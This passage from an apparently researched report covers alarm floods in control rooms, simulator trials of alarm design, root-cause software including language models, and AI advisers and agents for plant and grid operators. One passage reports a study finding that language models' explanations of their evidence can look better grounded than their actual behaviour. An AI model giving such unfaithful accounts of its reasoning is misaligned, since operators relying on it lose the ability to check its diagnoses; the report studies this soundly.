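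This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. Even if five of the six crews performed better with fewer alarms, the result would narrowly miss the lenient threshold on a simple count. If the alarms made no difference and each crew's result were a coin toss, at least five of six would come out ahead 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time. The researchers' own tests were more sensitive because they used the size of each difference, but with six crews and disturbances that varied greatly in difficulty, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The results make a very large benefit unlikely in that control room, but they don't show that there was none.

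The choice of display designs limits the result more than the sample does. The researchers left out a display that used only message lists because, based on earlier studies, they considered it unacceptable during a heavy flow of alarms. Even the version that kept every alarm used colours to show priority and gave important alarms fixed places. An operator with only a scrolling list has fewer ways to adapt. The researchers suggested repeating part of the experiment in a conventional control room, where operators depend more on alarms. They also wanted to test crews with no alarm system and crews with only an alarm system.

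The comments are the most useful part for designers because they show what each display was good for. Tiles let operators see at a glance which part of the plant was in trouble, but gave no times or values. Lists gave the order of events, which many operators wanted in order to work out what had started a disturbance, but full lists took too long to read. Operators disliked scrolling and often stopped doing it under pressure. Diagrams showed how an alarm related to the equipment around it, though some alarms were hidden on lower-level pages. The researchers therefore suggested using all three together.

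Several operators also worried that the strongest alarm reduction might remove something important, and one supported it only on the assumption that its logic was completely correct. The operators did not want to adjust the amount of reduction during a shift, because a colleague who did not know the setting might misread a quiet screen.

### A flood with and without alarm rationalisation

A newer simulator trial did find a difference in outcomes. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had the original alarms and paper procedures. A second had the same procedures, but its alarms had been rationalised, meaning reviewed to decide which should exist and how urgent each is. Two further groups also had on-screen procedures, and one of those had AI advice as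 well.

In two scenarios without an alarm flood, participants made errors at similar rates with the original and rationalised alarms. In the third scenario, part of the cooling system failed and an alarm flood followed. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes until a colleague outside could make the repair. Those with rationalised alarms failed significantly less often and kept the reactor stable for longer.

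How much rationalising the alarms helped is uncertain. One of the team's statistical models put the chance of success in the flood scenario at 22% with the original alarms and 52% with the rationalised ones, while the other put it at 31% and 38%. The researchers ran 31 tests comparing these two groups and found seven significant differences, five of them in the flood scenario. Only one or two would be expected by chance, so the difference between the groups is probably real. But one of the five flood results favoured the original alarms, whose users set the cooling more accurately.

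The two groups' plants also raised about the same number of alarms during the flood, so the advantage may have come more from how the system ranked and presented alarms than from fewer things going wrong. The participants with rationalised alarms acknowledged and silenced more alarms than the other group, which suggests they were keeping up.

Comparing the trial with the Halden study suggests that alarm design matters more for people with little experience and few other sources of information. The comparison can't prove this because the two studies differed in almost everything. Success in the trial also did not depend directly on diagnosis, since a participant could hold the temperature down without understanding why it was rising.

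Amazu and colleagues also aimed to predict failure from records that a control room already keeps, without eye trackers or sensors on the operator's head. Their better model used the scenario, the number of alarms, and what participants opened, acknowledged and adjusted. It classified 89.5% of cases correctly and caught about 78% of the failures. Since most attempts succeeded, a model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time.

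The number of alarms was the best predictor of errors, but more alarms don't necessarily cause more errors, because a participant who loses control of the reactor also sets off more alarms. The time people took to make their first move predicted nothing, which is a problem for the many experiments that use speed to measure success. When the researchers added questionnaires, participants' ratings of their own situation awareness and workload became strong predictors, and the number of alarms dropped out of the model. But participants who sensed that things were going badly may have reported lower awareness and higher workload for that reason.

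### Which experiments tested diagnosis?

The Louisiana experiments measured how quickly and accurately people responded to individual alarms. The Halden trial came closer to measuring diagnosis because it included questions about the state of the plant, but it did not separately score whether each crew had named the cause. Some older experiments did, including work led by Marshall, Kragt, Baker, Fujita and Fink. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed these experiments before the Halden trial.

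| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Measured finding the cause? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, 1982 | Students viewing still screens | Software removed some alarms | Yes | More correct diagnoses for some faults; no faster |
| Kragt, 1984 | 24 chemical-plant trainees | Fixed panel or scrolling list | No, errors and difficulty | The list was worse, especially with many alarms |
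| Baker, 1985 | Seven crews of two | Software removed about half the alarms; one version added diagrams | Yes | No significant difference in diagnosis |
| Fujita, 1988–89 | Nine crews of three operators | Colours showed changing priorities | Yes | First fault no faster; second fault faster in three of four scenarios |
| Fink, 1992 | 15 licensed operators | Software hid the alarms that usually follow a trip | No, noticing unusual alarms | Operators missed half as many |

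Experiments that change how alarms are displayed report gains more often than experiments that remove alarms. Kragt's explanation was that people recognise a fault by its pattern of alarms, which a scrolling list breaks up. *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) likewise starts from the view that alarm summary displays do not fully meet operators' needs in a plant upset. In a 2005 study, also for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, Errington found that a better operator interface cut the time to deal with events such as leaks and power failures by 41%. That figure covers only time, and it reflects a redesign of the whole interface, not just the alarm display.

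The results for diagnosis are weaker. Marshall's students diagnosed some faults better with fewer alarms, but they were looking at still pictures. Baker's team found no such benefit in a running simulation. Crews in that experiment detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of late ones, when many alarms were already on. Removing half the alarms did not close the gap. A plant that aims to halve its alarms may therefore succeed without helping its operators in a crisis.

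Fujita's result is more encouraging because the priority colours helped crews notice a second fault while they were busy with the first. The researchers attributed this to less mental fixation on the first fault. The colours made no difference to how quickly crews identified the first fault. At Three Mile Island, the crew found the closed feedwater valves long before the stuck relief valve, so help with the second fault could matter more than help with the first.

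Fink's experiment supports the same conclusion. Hiding the alarms that normally follow a trip made the unusual ones stand out, but one operator objected because the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. The Loviisa operators also used such alarms to confirm that a shutdown had gone as expected. Operators can use an alarm as evidence even when it needs no response, which is a good reason to keep suppressed alarms available instead of deleting them.

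## Can software find the root cause?

Hiding alarms shortens the list but leaves the diagnosis to the operator. Other software is designed to identify the initial fault. In some tests it succeeds every time, but the best results come from simulated plants with one fault at a time, always of a type already programmed into the software.

| Method | Input | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-alarm capture | Trip signals from one machine | Locks in whichever signal arrives first | One signal |
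| Hand-written rules | Current alarms | Compares them with patterns that engineers wrote in advance | The cause attached to the matching pattern |
| Cause-and-effect graph | Current alarms and a map of how equipment affects other equipment | Traces each alarm back along the map | A ranked list of faults |
| Bayesian network | Alarms present and absent, with probabilities | Updates the probability of each fault | A probability for each fault |
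| Statistical tests | Long records of alarms or readings | Checks whether one signal's past helps predict another | A map of likely influences |
| Matching past floods | The new flood and a library of diagnosed ones | Scores how similar the sequences are | The most similar past fault |
| Language model | Alarm logs, equipment lists, manuals, incident reports | Generates an answer in words | A named cause with an explanation |

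### Rules and first alarms

The compressor in the cooling-water example could trip because of hot oil, low oil pressure or vibration. Once it stops, the oil pressure falls and sets off the low-pressure alarm too, so a first-alarm device keeps only the earliest signal, which here is hot oil. Hot oil did trip the compressor, but the original fault was in a pump by the river.

A hand-written rule can cover more of the plant. For example, if pump A has stopped and the water pressure and flow are both low, the software could report the loss of pump A and list the reactor, column and compressor alarms beneath it. Engineers can read the rule and predict what it will do. But people have to maintain the rules by hand, which gets harder as a network grows more varied, as Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*.

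Simple rules can be hard to beat. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, simulated faults on maps of real telecom networks and compared several methods of finding the faulty device. The most accurate method on the first try was a one-line rule that picks the device with the earliest critical alarm. It was right in 65% of 200 incidents, against 60% for a language model and 29% for a random choice among the devices with alarms. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the results don't show whether the rule is better than the language model.

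The alarm's severity matters more to the rule than its timing. A version that ignored severity was right only 43% of the time. The simulation usually marked the faulty device's own alarm as critical, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge as a weakness. In a process plant, priority reflects urgency, so the alarm for a compressor about to trip could outrank the alarm for the pump that caused the trouble. Picking the earliest alarm also worked in 77% of cases on real telecom records. But those records didn't include diagnoses, so the researchers derived the right answers from a chart of which alarm types cause which. That method assumes that causes come before effects, which favours picking the earliest alarm.

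### Tracing alarms back along a map

In the simplest cause-and-effect graph, each link has a plus or a minus sign. A plus means the effect rises and falls with the cause, and a minus means it moves the opposite way. In the cooling example, water flow has minus links to column pressure and oil temperature, because less water raises both. When both alarms sound, the software follows the links back to low water flow and from there to pump A. A fouled condenser would explain the column pressure but not the hot oil, so the software ranks it lower.

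Song and colleagues tested this approach on a simulator of an American nuclear plant, using a graph of 25 possible faults. One of their scoring formulas raises a fault's score for each observation the fault explains, and lowers it for each observation the fault can't explain and each predicted observation that hasn't appeared. The three tests simulated a relief valve stuck open, a failed pump, and an injection of boric acid, which slows the nuclear reaction. The true fault ranked first in all three.

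The stuck relief valve is the fault from Three Mile Island. In the test, the second-ranked explanation was a leak elsewhere in the pressurizer, and the rising level in the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge decided between the two. The simulated leak lowered the water level in the pressurizer, but at Three Mile Island boiling elsewhere raised it. Software using a graph that included only the first effect would have treated the rising pressurizer level as evidence against a stuck valve, as the plant's procedure did.

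Gaps in the graph had a small effect even in the simulator. In the pump test, the graph accounted for only five of the six changes because it left out how the pump's flow cools the water leaving the circuit. The tests were also easier than a real alarm flood, since Song and colleagues treated any visible trend as an alarm, even if the reading hadn't reached its limit. And three tests are very few, since a method that was right half the time would get all three right about one time in eight.

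Similar software exists for power grids as well as nuclear plants. Song and colleagues report that EPRI developed a system that reads alarms from grid control systems and shows operators the initiating event and the chain of events that followed.

### Adding probabilities

A graph can show that two faults are both possible without showing which is more likely. A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the graph's links. *ALARMS* (2012), a design for aircraft warnings, describes how hazards cause alerts and how the software reasons back from alerts to hazards. If two separate systems can warn of a wrong altitude, an alert from one makes the hazard plausible, and a second alert from the other makes it more certain.

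Suppose the cooling-water flow has dropped and there are only two explanations, a pump trip or a blocked valve. Past records suggest that a pump trip is 80% likely and a blocked valve 20%. A "pump current low" alarm appears in 90% of pump trips and 10% of blockages. In 1,000 such incidents, the numbers would be:

| | Alarm appears | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pump trip (800) | 720 | 80 |
| Blocked valve (200) | 20 | 180 |

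If the alarm appears, the probability of a pump trip rises to 720 ÷ 740, or about 97%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 80 ÷ 260, or about 31%, and the blocked valve becomes the more likely explanation.

The second inference fails if the alarm couldn't have sounded. If someone has suppressed it or its sensor is dead, its absence is no evidence, and the probability of the pump trip should stay at 80%. Even if the alarm fails to get through only one time in ten for such reasons, its absence leaves that probability at 46% instead of 31%.

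A late alarm causes the same error for a while. In the cooling example, software that treated the late pump alarm as absent would have rated the wrong cause as more likely for almost a minute, while the operator was forming a first impression. The network therefore needs to include whether each alarm is working, suppressed or overdue. The control system should already have a list of suppressed alarms, but a dead sensor is harder to detect.

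The example also assumes that only one of the two faults has occurred. *ALARMS* uses a method called noisy-or, which allows for several faults at once by giving each its own chance of triggering the alarm. With both a pump trip and a blockage, the alarm would fail to appear only if neither fault triggered it. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the alarm would appear with probability 91%.

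### Learning the links from old records

Drawing a graph by hand for a plant with thousands of alarms is slow work, so researchers have tried to learn the links from records. A *Granger causality* test checks whether the past of signal A improves a prediction of signal B beyond what B's own past provides. *Transfer entropy* measures the same kind of improvement as a reduction in uncertainty, written H:

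transfer entropy from A to B = H(next B, given past B) − H(next B, given past B and past A).

If A's past adds nothing, the result is zero. The basic Granger test fits only straight-line relationships. Transfer entropy can also detect other kinds, but it generally needs more data.

Both methods detect whether one variable predicts another, which doesn't establish that it causes the other. In the cooling example, the column's pressure responds to the water flow before the compressor's oil temperature does, so the pressure predicts the temperature. A test that left out the water flow could wrongly identify the column as the cause of the compressor's problem. An operator who relied on that result would adjust the column while the oil kept heating.

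Links that software learns from real alarm logs can identify root causes less accurately than a random ordering of the alarms. *EvoCause* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 10,922 incidents from a telecom network in Jakarta, in which experts had marked the root-cause alarms. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly those alarms. A graph that a standard algorithm learned from the alarms alone was right 54% of the time, and a neural-network version of Granger causality was right 45% of the time. A random ordering scored 62%, and the best of the other existing methods reached 78%.

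Zan and colleagues then used the experts' past diagnoses to correct the graph. They showed a language model the cases the graph had got wrong, and the model proposed links to add, remove or reverse. Ordinary code rejected edits that would have created loops and kept the version that best fitted the diagnosed cases. The corrected graph was right on 90% of the incidents held back for testing. The figure was 82% when the researchers replaced the alarm names with meaningless codes, so the names helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them. During a live incident, the software looks up the active alarms in the finished graph, without using the language model, and picks those with no cause among the others.

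Bregoli and colleagues learned a Bayesian network from more than three years of records covering 138 alarms at the Swedish research facility. Their network estimates how the state of one alarm changes the rate at which others switch on and off. In one part of the plant, an alarm for excessive speed appeared to lead to seven others. The documentation and an experienced operator confirmed four of the links, but neither source had suggested the other three. Those three could be real connections that nobody had noticed, or coincidences. The log alone is not enough to tell which, and few owners would trip equipment on purpose to test the links.

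Other researchers have so far worked on simulated plants. *LMT* learns its graph from written alarm records, and *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* turns the recorded order of alarms into a map of the plant.

### Matching a flood to earlier ones

Sequence alignment compares the current alarm flood with a library of past floods, so it needs no map. Suppose one past flood followed a pump trip and set off alarms for column pressure, water pressure, water flow, a stopped pump and oil temperature, in that order. The current flood is the same except that the water-pressure alarm is missing. The software lines up the two lists and leaves a gap for the missing alarm. If each match earns two points and each gap loses one, the pair scores seven out of a possible ten. The software repeats this for every flood in the library and shows the operator the best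 match, ideally with a note of what fixed the problem last time.

Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris (2021), in *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals*, also used the order of alarms, but they trained a statistical model that treats the fault as a hidden condition and the alarms as its visible signs. They tested it on ten faults, such as stuck valves and drifting gauges, in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used in research. After 65 training runs, the model identified the fault in all 42 test runs when it had the complete list of alarms, and in at least 90% of them once it had more than three alarms. A simpler method, which compared how often one alarm directly followed another, identified the fault in 36 of the 42.

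Most of the model's mistakes on short lists came from confusing faults in the same control loop, which set off nearly the same alarms at first. Each diagnosis took less than a second on a laptop processor. But Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris prepared the training data by counting an alarm only if it had lasted five minutes. If a live version needed the same filter, the operator would wait five minutes for a diagnosis. That delay might be acceptable for a slow fault in a chemical plant, but the final cascade in Spain took less than half a minute.

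### What language models add

Much useful evidence is in writing, such as manuals, shift notes and reports of earlier faults, which older methods can't easily use. According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers AI for running computer systems, earlier software started from automatically detected anomalies and gave a location or category of failure. Language models can start from a person's incident report, draw on documentation and code, and write an explanation of the cause.

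*TN-AutoRCA* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 530 fault scenarios built from the equipment and alarms of working telecom base stations. The models were given the alarms, a map of the equipment and a set of candidate causes. The best model included 97% of the true causes in its answers, but only 46% of the causes it named were correct, giving a combined score (F1) of 63%. An operator would get a list that nearly always contained the answer but had more wrong entries than right ones. These were 2025 models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested on a different task in late 2026, still did no better than a one-line rule.

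Letting the model query the network's records before answering made little difference there, raising its accuracy from 60% to 62.5%. In a smaller run of 40 incidents, the model made 263 queries, 101 of them for recent changes to the equipment. A rule that picked the most recent change as the cause did worse than random guessing.

Training a model for the specific task can help far more. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to diagnose slow 5G connections from network measurements, which are easier to work with than a flood of alarms. The model first checks a few conditions, such as whether the test vehicle was moving faster than 40 km/h, and then chooses among the remaining causes. It was right 94% of the time on one dataset, while a model about twenty times larger without this training scored 13%. But the conditions came from the benchmark's definitions of the causes, so the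 training partly taught the model how the answers had been defined. The same method scored 65% on a second dataset, from a laboratory network.

Wu and colleagues instead used language models to write and repeatedly revise a diagnostic program, which reached an F1 score of 92%. But the software judged each revision on the same 530 cases used for the final score, so the score measures how well the program fits those cases, not how it would handle new ones.

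A written explanation could help an operator check a diagnosis if it describes the evidence the model used. *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (2026) found that, under difficult conditions, language models' explanations of what evidence they used could look better grounded than their behaviour was. An operator who reads "because the pump current is low" may therefore see a plausible reason that had little to do with the diagnosis. Targeted correction improved both the diagnoses and the grounding, but the researchers have not yet tested the method on full-scale grid work.

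### Simulated plants and real logs

| Evaluation | Data | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris | Simulated chemical plant | 10 faults, 42 runs | 100% with all alarms |
| Song and colleagues | Simulated nuclear plant | 3 faults | True cause first each time |
| Wu and colleagues | Scenarios built from real telecom equipment and alarms | 530 scenarios | 63% used directly; 92% for a program tuned on the same cases |
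| Zan and colleagues | Real telecom logs | Held-out fifth of 10,922 incidents | 90% |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | Simulated faults on real telecom maps | 200 incidents | 65% for a rule; 60% for a language model |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. Choosing among ten known faults is easier than finding one device among hundreds, and naming the exact set of causes is harder than naming one of them. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do. A random ordering scored 62% on the Jakarta logs, which suggests that many of those incidents had few candidates to choose from.

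The strongest evidence from real logs comes from telecom networks. As in a power grid, one failure in a telecom network affects a wide area through known connections. Telecom networks are less like refineries, where temperatures drift for minutes and automatic control can hide a fault. None of these evaluations tested a language model on the alarm log of a working plant or grid.

### Why field performance is likely to be lower

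**Faults nobody listed.** The model tested on the Tennessee Eastman process always chooses one of its ten faults. Bayesian networks can have the same problem. Suppose a strange pattern of alarms appears in only one in 1,000 pump trips and one in 1,000 blockages. A network with just those two causes would still give the pump trip an 80% probability, because it can't consider any other cause. If engineers add "something else", with a starting probability of 5% and a 5% chance of producing such a pattern, its probability rises to about 72%. Engineers have to guess both 5% figures, though, because there are no records of a fault that has never happened.

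**Several faults at once.** In the cooling example, software that looks for a single fault would probably name the stopped pump and miss the fouled condenser. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris assume one fault at a time, and Song and colleagues concede that their system can't tell whether an alarm flood has one cause or several. Checking combinations soon takes much more computation, because 25 possible faults make 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, even if some of those can't occur together.

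A plant modifies its equipment for decades, and each change can make part of a graph of alarm links or a library of past alarm floods wrong without any visible sign. For example, a model trained before the Toledo refinery changed its level gauge would have given wrong results with the new one. Zan and colleagues assume that the links between alarms stay the same, and they tested their graph on incidents from the same network over the same five months.

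**Missing alarms.** Missing alarms mattered most among the sources of difficulty that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru removed from their simulation one at a time. Delivering every alarm raised the accuracy of their best rule by 15 percentage points. The hardest cases were the 12 in which a site had lost power, because a site without power can't report its own failure. The rule and the language model failed in all 12, while two methods that searched the network map for a silent site succeeded in 12 and 10 of them. Those two methods could name a device that had raised no alarm, which most of the others couldn't do. The corrected graph from Jakarta can also only pick alarms that sounded.

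Software can mistake a correlation for a cause and still predict well for years if the plant always runs the same way. The false link from column to compressor would hold as long as both lost their cooling water together. It would fail the first time the column's condenser fouled while the compressor's water supply was normal, and the software might then give the operator a false warning of compressor trouble.

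A benchmark's data can also contain the answers. In an early version of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's data, an ordinary-looking field recorded each alarm's part in the fault, and a program that read only that field would have scored 70%. They found and removed the leak, and now test for others. Without such a test, researchers could mistake a program that reads leaked answers for one that can find the root cause.

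### Shortlists, reasons and "unknown"

Developers have answers to some of these objections, such as offering several candidates. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris's model can report the second most likely fault as well as the first, which should help with faults in the same control loop. In the telecom simulation, one of the map-searching methods ranked the right device first in 58% of incidents and in its top three in 79%. The language model improved much less, from 60% to 67%. A shortlist suits an operator who can check three pumps from the desk in a minute. If each check means sending someone across the site, or if lines are tripping seconds apart, checking two wrong candidates causes a serious delay.

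Song and colleagues stress that operators can inspect the reasoning in their graph. If the software ranks pump A as the most likely cause, the operator can follow the chain from the pump to the water flow to the hot oil and check it against the flow reading. The chain is more dependable than a language model's explanation of its own reasoning, because the software used the chain to produce the ranking. However, the chain won't show a link that the engineers left out of the graph.

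The usual way to deal with changed equipment and false links is to keep correcting the model. Zan and colleagues' method could take in new diagnoses as experts make them, and the researchers plan to allow for hidden common causes, links that change over time and mistakes in the experts' labels. Continual correction suits a telecom network with thousands of diagnosed incidents in a few months. At a nuclear plant or a well-run refinery, there may be only a handful of serious alarm floods to learn from, so the model would have to rely on simulators and engineering knowledge.

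Software can also report "unknown" instead of naming a cause. A graph-based system could do this when its best candidate leaves several alarms unexplained, and a Bayesian network could do it when no fault's probability passes a set threshold. Suppose a program diagnoses 100 alarm floods and gets 80 right. If it reported "unknown" in place of its 20 least certain diagnoses, and 12 of those would have been wrong, it would be right in 72 of the remaining 80, or 90%. Operators would have to diagnose 20 floods unaided but would receive 8 wrong answers instead of 20.

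Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, but the usual scores ignore this difference. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru count an unusable reply as a miss, the same as naming the wrong device, and exact-match scoring does the same. Developers who want to rank highly on these scores therefore have a strong incentive to make their software guess.

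## Does AI advice help the people in charge?

Software that names the right cause helps only if the operator acts on it, and a wrong answer does harm only if the operator believes it. What counts is how often the person and the software together get it right. Suppose the software recommends the right response in 90 of 100 upsets. An operator who always follows it will be right 90 times. For an operator who checks the advice first, the result is

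share right = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

where *a* is the share of advice that is right, *f* is the share of right advice that the operator wrongly rejects, and *c* is the share of wrong advice that the operator replaces with the right response.

If the software is right 90% of the time, an operator who rejects 5% of its right advice and corrects half of its wrong advice will be right 90.5% of the time, slightly better than the software alone. An operator who rejects 10% of the right advice and corrects only a fifth of the wrong advice will be right 83% of the time. Checking this software's advice improves the result only if the share of wrong advice the operator corrects is more than nine times the share of right advice the operator rejects. If the software were right 99% of the time, an operator who rejected 2% of its right advice could not improve on it, even by correcting every error.

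An experiment in which all the advice is good can measure *f* but not *c*. Researchers have to include bad advice to find out whether the operator is a real check on the software, and the main trials so far have not included any.

### Students with an AI adviser

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 students ran the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier. All had procedures on screen. About half also had a suggestion box that showed the cause of a developing fault, even before the alarm, along with the steps to take and the exact setting for the control that needed adjusting.

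Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first two, the pressure in a methanol tank fell because a controller or the nitrogen supply had failed. The third repeated the cooling failure and alarm flood from the trial of rationalised alarms.

| Measure | Students with AI advice, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
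| Plant diagrams opened | Fewer |
| Perceived workload | Lower |
| Recovery of the plant | About the same |
| Situation awareness | Lower in the detailed results, higher in the abstract and conclusion |
| Overall performance | Worse in the detailed results, better in the discussion |

Abbas and colleagues do not resolve the contradictions in the last two rows. Lower awareness would fit the eye-tracking data, because students with the suggestion box looked mainly at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust. They could react faster while learning less about the plant. But within the AI group, the students who followed the suggestions most closely tended to have better awareness, so the advice may have affected students differently.

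The advice helped least during the alarm flood, when operators would need it most. Students with the suggestion box still struggled to recover the plant and to follow the recommended values precisely. A value that keeps changing with the state of the reactor is hard to follow while other alarms arrive.

Abbas and colleagues treated the software's recommended values as optimal, so the trial can't show whether students would have noticed a bad recommendation. The analysis was exploratory, with about two dozen people in each group, and the students knew little about control rooms. Both groups appear to come from the 92-person trial used to compare original and rationalised alarms, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

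Hsieh and colleagues (2012), cited by Abbas and colleagues, found a clearer benefit in an earlier nuclear experiment. They asked 32 graduate students to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions. With decision support, the students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time. The task ended once they chose a procedure, so it came closer to measuring diagnosis but left out the harder work of controlling the plant afterwards.

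Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to use the plant's records to predict when a student was about to fail, and report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm-flood scenario. They suggest such a model could prompt the software to offer to take over, but they haven't tested this. An operator who is already losing control would be badly placed to judge the offer.

### A warning when the software is unsure

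Software could help operators catch bad advice by warning them when it might be wrong. Researchers at RTE, the French grid company, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) that people could no longer keep up with the growing amount of information by supervision alone. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues designed a competition for software that runs a simulated grid and alerts the operator when it has low confidence in its actions.

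The competitors' programs had to keep all customers supplied for a week while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The programs could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power plants. Each could also send an alert naming which of three regions it predicted trouble in.

An alert counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. With less than 10 minutes, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and Marot and colleagues considered alerts more than 60 minutes ahead too vague to be useful. The best time was 35 minutes ahead. The program lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alert and earned 100 for avoiding the blackout.

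To discourage constant alerts, the competition gave each program an "attention budget" of at most three units. Each alert used one unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day. A program that sent three alerts in quick succession would have to wait 16 hours before it could send another, even if the grid got into trouble in the meantime.

The two best programs made both kinds of mistake. In one simulated week, the runner-up sent its last alert 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner sent some alerts only ten minutes before a blackout, often because the opponent had just disconnected an important line.

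The winner got through 16 of 24 weeks without a blackout and gave a valid warning of five of its eight failures. It averaged 0.63 alerts a day, or roughly 80 over the time it was running. Most were not followed by a blackout, though some may have been justified by a real risk that the program then avoided. Fewer than one alert a day would add little to an operator's workload, but after weeks of alerts with no blackout, an operator may stop taking them seriously.

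Marot and colleagues then tried a simple rule that sent an alert when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with a program that did nothing to fix the grid, but in only 10 when paired with a capable program. Adding a simulation of the next line failure raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable program handles the obvious problems itself, so the failures it leaves to a person are harder to foresee.

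No operators took part in any of this. The budget is a guess about human attention, and nobody checked whether 35 minutes is enough for a person who has not been running the grid to understand its state and choose a response. An alert of this kind could have reached FirstEnergy's operators in time, but the final voltage rise in Spain was too fast for such an alert to help.

### Tests with real grid operators

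TenneT, a grid company based in the Netherlands, has an AI adviser called GridOptions in its control room. GridOptions identifies lines that may become overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to reconfigure substations to prevent overloads. The operator sees several options, with the evidence for and against each, and decides which to use, if any. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) expect this to reduce blind acceptance and blind rejection of its advice, because the operator has to compare options instead of answering yes or no.

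In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 steps in the control room, such as finding the congested hours and opening the drawing of a substation. Nobody failed a step, and four operators needed no help. The group scored 90 out of 100 for completing the steps and 69 for trust in AI.

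Three of the operators also rated the tool, scoring its workload at zero and its usability at 92. Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of the three for doing especially well in the first session, so these ratings may be too favorable.

The results show that operators can use GridOptions, but not that it improves their decisions, because nobody compared their plans with plans made without it. Viebahn and colleagues also say they did not test what happens when the AI offers a poorer solution or when operators are under stress. Operators planning for the next day have time to check a suggestion, but they would not have that time during a cascading failure.

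The quality of a decision is hard to measure on a grid because several responses may work. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure it for software that recommends responses to the possible loss of equipment, in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They would record how long the operator takes, how many changes they make to the grid and how far the grid remains outside its limits. They would also monitor the operator's heartbeat as a sign of mental effort and ask about trust. But they tried the method on only one pilot participant, which is enough to find faults in the method but not to show whether the advice helps.

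The European project AI4REALNET, which funded the GridOptions evaluation, is preparing broader tests for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report on its work up to September 2025, lists 62 measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for assessing workload and trust. It describes how the project will test people working with AI but gives no results from such tests.

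The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, applies the idea of warning operators in advance. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) describes one component that predicts when the AI itself is likely to fail, and others that suggest actions or show how uncertain a forecast is. The partners planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use the software.

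### OperAItor: agents that act on the plant

Vyas and Mercangöz built OperAItor to study software that makes decisions itself instead of advising the operator. Its language-model agents respond to faults in the simulated chemical plant discussed earlier in this report.

When a statistical monitor confirms that something is wrong, a diagnosis program ranks the likely faults. Other software looks up the equipment involved and the available remedies, and a language model then proposes up to three commands. The allowed commands are to change a controller's target, reduce the feed, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. The model can't change a trip limit, bypass the protection or move a valve directly.

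Before a command reaches the plant, OperAItor can check it by having the same language model judge the proposal, by simulating the next 30 minutes, or by applying written rules about evidence, authority and procedure, with or without a simulation. If the check rejects a proposal, the model can try again, up to four attempts in all.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. The plant stopped in 18 of them when there were no agents and no operator. The next table shows how many times it stopped when the agents responded to new alarms and other signs of a fault.

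| Language model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents clearly did better than no operator at all, but that is a weak test because a working plant would have one. Many of the successes came from starting a standby pump after the main one tripped, and a simple automatic changeover might have achieved some of the same results. A comparison with trained operators, which Vyas and Mercangöz say their scenarios would allow, would be more informative.

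The checks made little difference for three of the four models. The rules helped the weakest model a great deal, perhaps because having to state its evidence and procedure steered it towards a usable command. In an earlier version, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted, the checks mattered more. The plant stopped in nine scenarios with no check, in eleven with the model judging itself, and in five with either simulation or rules.

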